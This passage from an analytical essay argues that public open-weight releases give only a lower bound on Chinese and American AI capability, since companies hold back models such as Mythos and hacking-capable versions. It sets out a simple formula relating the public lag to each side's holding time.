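Webster (2026) argued in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that Beijing could easily stop open-weight releases but had not yet decided how to balance openness against security. He doubted that fear of dissidents would prompt a crackdown, since the state already monitors the domestic internet closely, but thought hacking risks might. The October draft supports his view because it singles out hacking tools and makes open release easy for most other technology.

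Smaller laboratories may face more financial pressure. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese open-weight developers could face funding difficulties as early as late 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. A company short of money might build weaker models, or build good ones and sell access instead of releasing the weights. Someone watching only Hugging Face would see no strong new model in either case.

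### Unreleased models in both countries

American companies also have models the public can't use. In July, three months after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, only some "trusted" US organisations had access to Mythos, according to The Straits Times.

Government decisions can even make the best publicly available models less capable. In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government lifted the restriction on Fable after Anthropic added new safeguards. Anyone judging American ability by the models on sale would have recorded a decline in June, even though Anthropic's engineers were as skilled as before.

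Public models therefore give a lower bound on what each country can build. They don't give a lower bound on the gap between the countries, because both sides may be holding something back. If a Chinese company publicly reaches a level some months after an American one, the gap between the dates when they first built such models is

public lag + American holding time − Chinese holding time

where the holding time is how long a company has a model before releasing it. Suppose the public lag is six months. If the American company waited three months and the Chinese company one, the real gap is eight months. If the waits were the other way round, it is four.

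### Reasons to show the best work soon

Companies that need customers, investors and staff have strong reasons to keep the holding time short. Webster writes that DeepSeek's success showed Chinese start-ups how much attention an open release can bring when they are looking for money and talent. A shortage of chips makes it hard for them to serve many users while training the next model, and open weights let other companies do some of the serving. Interconnects says that appearing to keep up with the frontier is crucial to these companies' fundraising. Both Moonshot and DeepSeek were seeking stock market listings in July.

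Waiting is also risky because models become outdated quickly. According to Hugging Face, engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average and peaks almost immediately after release. A start-up that kept a finished model secret for three months would risk launching it after a rival had released something better.

This is a convincing argument against the idea that Moonshot or Z.ai has a general-purpose model far ahead of anything it sells. It also suggests that Chinese companies release models soon after training them, so the real gap with the United States could be somewhat longer than the public one if more American models are held back, as Mythos was. But American companies also have a reason to release quickly, since they want customers and investors too, and neither country's laboratories routinely publish when they finish training.

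The argument is weaker for weights, because a company can show off a model without releasing it. Alibaba got its benchmark scores into the news and its model onto Arena while withholding the weights. The argument is weakest for hacking ability, where a public release can get a company in trouble with both governments. Even there, Moonshot got some of the credit by publishing the score of the more dangerous version of K3.1 Pro while keeping that version to itself.
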